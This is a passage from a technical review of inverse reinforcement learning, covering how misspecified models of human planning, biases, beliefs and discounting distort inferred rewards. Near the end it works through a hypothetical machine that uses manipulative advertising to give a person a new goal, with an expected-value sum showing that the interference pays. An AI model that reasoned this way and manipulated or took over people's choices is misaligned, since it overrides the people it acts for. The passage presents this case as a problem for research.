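The constant c leaves a small gap in the argument. Under a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, a language in which minimising took 10 bits more than maximising would favour the natural interpretation of the behaviour by about 1,000 to 1. But those odds would come from the choice of language, and observing more behaviour could not change them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

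Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the acceptable pair, which agrees with human judgements about which choices are mistakes, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable pair has to specify how much of each price is preference and how much is bias, for every good and every person. They offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of an acceptable pair. Their argument doesn't depend much on the conjecture, because if it is false, the acceptable pair may be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and simplicity still doesn't single it out.

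Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the planner that ignores the reward is still among the simplest. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the planner that maximises immediate reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect others to take their place.

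### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the task requires *normative assumptions*, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and they can't come from observation alone. Exact optimisation and noisy rationality are both assumptions of this kind, but they are too strong to be true of people.

A weaker assumption is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, whatever their rewards are. This excludes the planner that minimises reward and the planner that ignores it. It doesn't exclude a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, because under that reward all of the person's actions are optimal. To exclude that reward, we need an assumption about the reward itself, for example that it depends only on the state.

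People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. A machine could perhaps adopt the same assumptions, but people's agreement has limits. In 1984, Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about choice under risk, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

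Another option is to build in the biases that psychologists have found. Skalse and Abate list models of people who are sensitive to risk and of people who discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them most impatient about the near future. One can also try to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. If the observer knows the reward on some tasks, such as games scored in points, the person's behaviour there shows how they plan. To use the result elsewhere, the observer has to assume that the person cared about the points and plans the same way in other tasks.

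*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested known biases in simulations. When the observer knew the type of bias, the bias sometimes hindered reward inference and sometimes helped it. Noise is also a departure from optimal behaviour, and it helps too. Wrongly assuming that the person was noisily rational did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom of a grid because the reward at the top is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

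### Evidence beyond behaviour

An observer might also learn how the person reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. Either she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his confidence that he will. Both rewards explain her choice, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

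If we could inspect the procedure in her head, we could tell which of two it was. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and matches the bet if the chance is below one half. But to read the procedure this way, we have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and that also requires interpretation.

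In practice we would watch Alice on other occasions, for example when she knew Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we can learn from those occasions only because we already make many normative assumptions about people. They are right, but the assumptions may be mild. If Alice knows she holds the winning hand and matches Bob's bet, we only have to assume that she isn't trying to do the opposite of what she wants.

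### Which wrong models do no harm

Skalse and Abate work out which planners a person could follow without causing an algorithm that assumes a different planner to infer the wrong reward. The algorithm returns a reward that perfectly explains the person's policy under the assumed planner. The set of such planners depends on whether the observer wants to know only the optimal policies in the current environment or how all policies rank there.

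| Assumed model | Harmless errors, for finding the optimal policies | Harmless errors, for ranking all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimiser | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong λ |
| Noisily rational | some, with no simple description | a wrong λ |

The Boltzmann-rational model, in which the person plans without allowing for later mistakes, can be wrong in many ways and still identify the best policy. The person's mistakes could follow a normal distribution instead of the one the model assumes, or be more frequent in some states than in others, as long as the person still takes the best action most often. Ranking all policies also requires knowing how much better one action is than another. For that, the only harmless error is a wrong λ, because it just rescales the reward.

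No standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, however small the error. The exception is a wrong discount factor in an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next. Using the distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, Skalse and Abate show that the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one. For the discount factor, the argument combines their results on transfer with the triangle inequality:

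1. Suppose first that we judge rewards at a discount factor that differs from the person's. Some pair of rewards then leads to exactly the same behaviour by the person but has a distance of 1.
2. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so the algorithm returns the same reward. This reward can't be closer than 0.5 to both.
3. Suppose instead that we judge rewards at the person's actual discount factor. This differs from the one that the observer assumes, so some pair of rewards that the observer's model cannot distinguish has a distance of 1. Both fit the data, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more from the true reward.

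The proof relies on potential shaping, so it also applies to any new model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. As with transfer, the errors would be smaller if the observer had good reason to exclude very large rewards.

Skalse and Abate also consider small changes in the policy, which might come from an unmodelled bias or from having too few observations. They prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is safe against such changes. The problem arises when the reward is close to zero. A noisily rational demonstrator with λ = 1 who gets 0.001 for reaching R heads there 50.025% of the time, and one who loses 0.001 heads there 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error in the policy is enough to confuse two opposite rewards. They point out that a person is unlikely to have a reward so close to zero, and that requiring rewards to have a minimum size would exclude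 this counterexample.

They conclude that one should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check what it has learned. Their results concern the worst case with unlimited data, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They describe the reward by parameters θ, and the observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable under the assumed model of the person. They assume that the data identify θ uniquely and treat cases where they don't as a separate problem. They then compare the error in θ with the error in the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.

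The first result is negative and concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any model and any recorded actions, there could be a person who is as close to the model as one likes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person behaves exactly as the model predicts except under one particular reward, where the probability has a sharp spike at each recorded action. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence between the person and the model, but they make the recorded actions the most likely ones. The theorem states that the squared error is above half the largest squared distance between any two rewards. This is too strong if the inferred reward lies in the middle of the range, where the error can't exceed a quarter of that squared distance, but even that error is very large.

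As Hong and colleagues point out, no real person has a bias aimed at exactly the actions that someone happened to record. They exclude such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*, which means that as θ changes, the logarithm of every action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c. They then prove that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person and the model,

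where the divergence is taken at the true reward and averaged over the states that the person visits. With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The most probable parameters θ̂ are the ones at which the model's predictions diverge least from the person's behaviour.
2. Because the log-probabilities curve downwards at rate c, the divergence at the true θ exceeds the divergence at θ̂ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them.
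3. The divergence at θ̂ cannot be negative, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times the divergence at the true θ.

Hong and colleagues require log-concavity of both the model and the person, but this version of the argument requires it only of the model, where the observer can check it.

For example, suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a goal worth 3 that she reaches two steps later. Her discount factor is 0.5 and λ = 1. The discounted value of the goal is 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so she chooses it 44% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor γ̂ estimates the goal's value g by solving γ̂²g = 0.75. The table gives this estimate and, for an observer who knows that g is between 0 and 3, the bound on the error.

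| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the goal | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 2.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 2.07 | 2.55 |

A small error in the discount factor has little effect here, but a large one reverses the conclusion. At a discount factor of 0.9, the observer thinks that the goal is worth less than the immediate reward, although it is worth three times as much.

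This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because the example has one unknown number and the behaviour determines it. If the reward could also change by potential shaping, the action probabilities would stay constant as the shaping changed. With no downward curvature in that direction, c would be zero and there would be no bound. Assuming strong log-concavity therefore rules out the ambiguity that the negative results depend on. The assumption is reasonable for a reward with a few well-chosen parameters, but not for one that can be any function of states and actions.

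Log-concavity can fail even with a single reward parameter. Suppose going up lets the agent reach either of two goals, one worth θ and the other worth 10 − θ, while another direction leads to something worth 6. Going up is then best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive, which log-concavity does not allow. Hong and colleagues describe a similar case on a 3 × 3 grid.

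They also bound the divergence for two specific biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. A similar formula covers wrong beliefs about transitions. Both bounds shrink to zero with the size of the bias, but they are very loose when people are patient. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. Someone who always took an action to which the model gave a chance of one in a million would have a divergence of only 13.8.

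### Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested the theory on three small grids. The reward was 3 for reaching a goal and 1 for reaching a nearer waypoint, and lava trapped anyone who stepped into it. Moves went astray 30% of the time, which made the longer route to the goal dangerous. The observer knew everything except the goal's reward. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves went astray and favored the goal too much, while others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. In all three grids, a small divergence from the assumed model led to a small error in the inferred reward.

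The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game with continuous states in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing the game with simplified controls and trained a policy to imitate them. People generally failed to allow for gravity. When the pad was off to one side, they tended to crash before they got far enough across. An observer who assumed they were skilled pilots would infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal flying towards the human policy, the error in the pad's inferred position fell steadily, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

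This is encouraging because the mistakes were real, not designed to suit the theory. But ten people playing one game with one unknown number is a small test. Hong and colleagues also improved the model by mixing in the human policy, which they had learned using the pad's true position. The experiment therefore shows that a better model of people gives a better reward, but not how to find that model when the reward is unknown.

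### Mistaken beliefs

The pilots who crashed wanted to reach the pad but were wrong about the effect of gravity. Psychologists have found that people also underestimate the effect of inertia on moving objects and overestimate their control over chance events. A person with false beliefs about the transitions plans according to those beliefs, so an observer who assumes the beliefs are correct will explain the behaviour by a reward the person doesn't have.

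Suppose a person chooses between a certain reward worth 1 and a gamble on a prize worth 2. The chance of winning is 50%, but she thinks it is 90%. With λ = 1, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to her, and she takes it 69% of the time. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds solves 0.5g = 1.8 and concludes that the prize is worth g = 3.6 to her. Her choices determine only the product of belief and value, so the observer cannot distinguish a high estimate of the odds from a strong desire for the prize.

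This ambiguity extends to whole policies. For any policy that takes every action sometimes, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that explains it, whatever transition probabilities we assume. Action frequencies from one environment therefore can't refute any hypothesis about a noisily rational person's beliefs unless we restrict the reward.

Rawat and Rust say that structural econometricians aim to infer rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together from people's choices. A common way to make this possible is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from recorded outcomes. This assumption is plausible for an experienced manager who decides when to replace bus engines, but clearly wrong for people flying a simulated spacecraft for the first time.

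Without that assumption, the observer can separate belief from value by changing the stakes. Suppose the observer adds a bonus worth 1 to the prize. The gamble is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the person, and she takes it 85% of the time. The log-odds of gambling have risen by 0.9, the probability she assigns to winning. Dividing the gamble's original value, 1.8, by 0.9 gives the original value of the prize, 2. If λ is unknown, the observer can also add the same bonus to the certain option. The ratio of the sizes of the two effects on the log-odds again gives the person's belief. This method works only if the observer knows what the bonus is worth to the person and the bonus doesn't change her beliefs, though she may reasonably suspect worse odds when she sees a larger prize.

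The observer can also ask people what they expect to happen, or watch them where the outcomes are obvious. According to Hong and colleagues, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues (2018) explicitly modelled people's beliefs about the dynamics and found that learning these beliefs made the inferred reward more accurate.

A discount factor affects a person's choices in the same way as a belief. In the earlier example with the delayed goal, a bonus of 1 at the goal would raise the log-odds by 0.5² = 0.25 and so reveal the person's discount factor. If a pilot's belief about gravity is false, a machine that helps the pilot should use the true value. But a discount factor of 0.5 may be a bias that the person regrets, or she may really care that little about the future. More choices of the same kind would let us estimate the number more precisely, but deciding whether a machine acting for her should adopt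 it requires a normative assumption.

### One task, or everything a person values

How much this matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. The table compares the narrow aim of predicting or copying what people do in one familiar task with the broad aim of knowing what a person values in situations nobody has observed.

| | Narrow aim | Broad aim |
|---|---|---|
| The person's mistakes | The person usually takes the best action, or the data show the mistakes directly | The model describes the mistakes correctly, including in unfamiliar situations |
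| Beliefs and discounting | They may stay mixed up with the reward as long as they don't change | The observer has separated them from the reward |
| Several rewards fit | Harmless if they all predict the same behaviour | Extra data or a true assumption has to narrow them down |
| Features of the reward | They cover what matters in the task | They cover everything the person cares about |

Barnes and colleagues learned route preferences from Google Maps trips for a mostly narrow purpose. Drivers repeat similar trips, and new trips soon show whether the recommendations suit them. A fitted function that does not separate a dislike of hills from a false belief that hilly roads are slow may still recommend routes that drivers would choose.

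Even within one task, a machine that is supposed to do better than the people it learned from must meet stricter requirements. An autopilot that inferred the pad's position from the ten players, assuming they were experts, would fly skilfully to the wrong place. It needs a correct account of their mistakes, even if it is only ever used in that game.

Under the broad aim, the machine may be able to change the person, a problem that may never arise with a single task. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can use manipulative advertising, or more drastic means, to make someone eagerly pursue a new goal. Different pairs of planner and reward then fit the person's behaviour perfectly. One describes a rational person who truly values the new goal in this situation, and another describes a person whose original values have not changed but whose behaviour the machine has taken over.

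A machine that is unsure which description of a person's values is right may still choose to interfere. Suppose the person can score at most 5 under their original values. The machine could give them a new goal that is very easy to satisfy, which would score 100 if it counted as a true value and 4.5 under the original values. If the machine assigns only a 1% probability to the new goal being a true value, interfering has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, which is more than 5. The machine also has a reason to take over if it is sure of the original values but the person pursues them badly. Behaviour can't show that this would be wrong, because that depends on a judgement about how much it matters that people make their own choices.

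Hong and colleagues also point out that people want different things, and that inverse reinforcement learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine several people's rewards. A better model of human error would not answer these questions.
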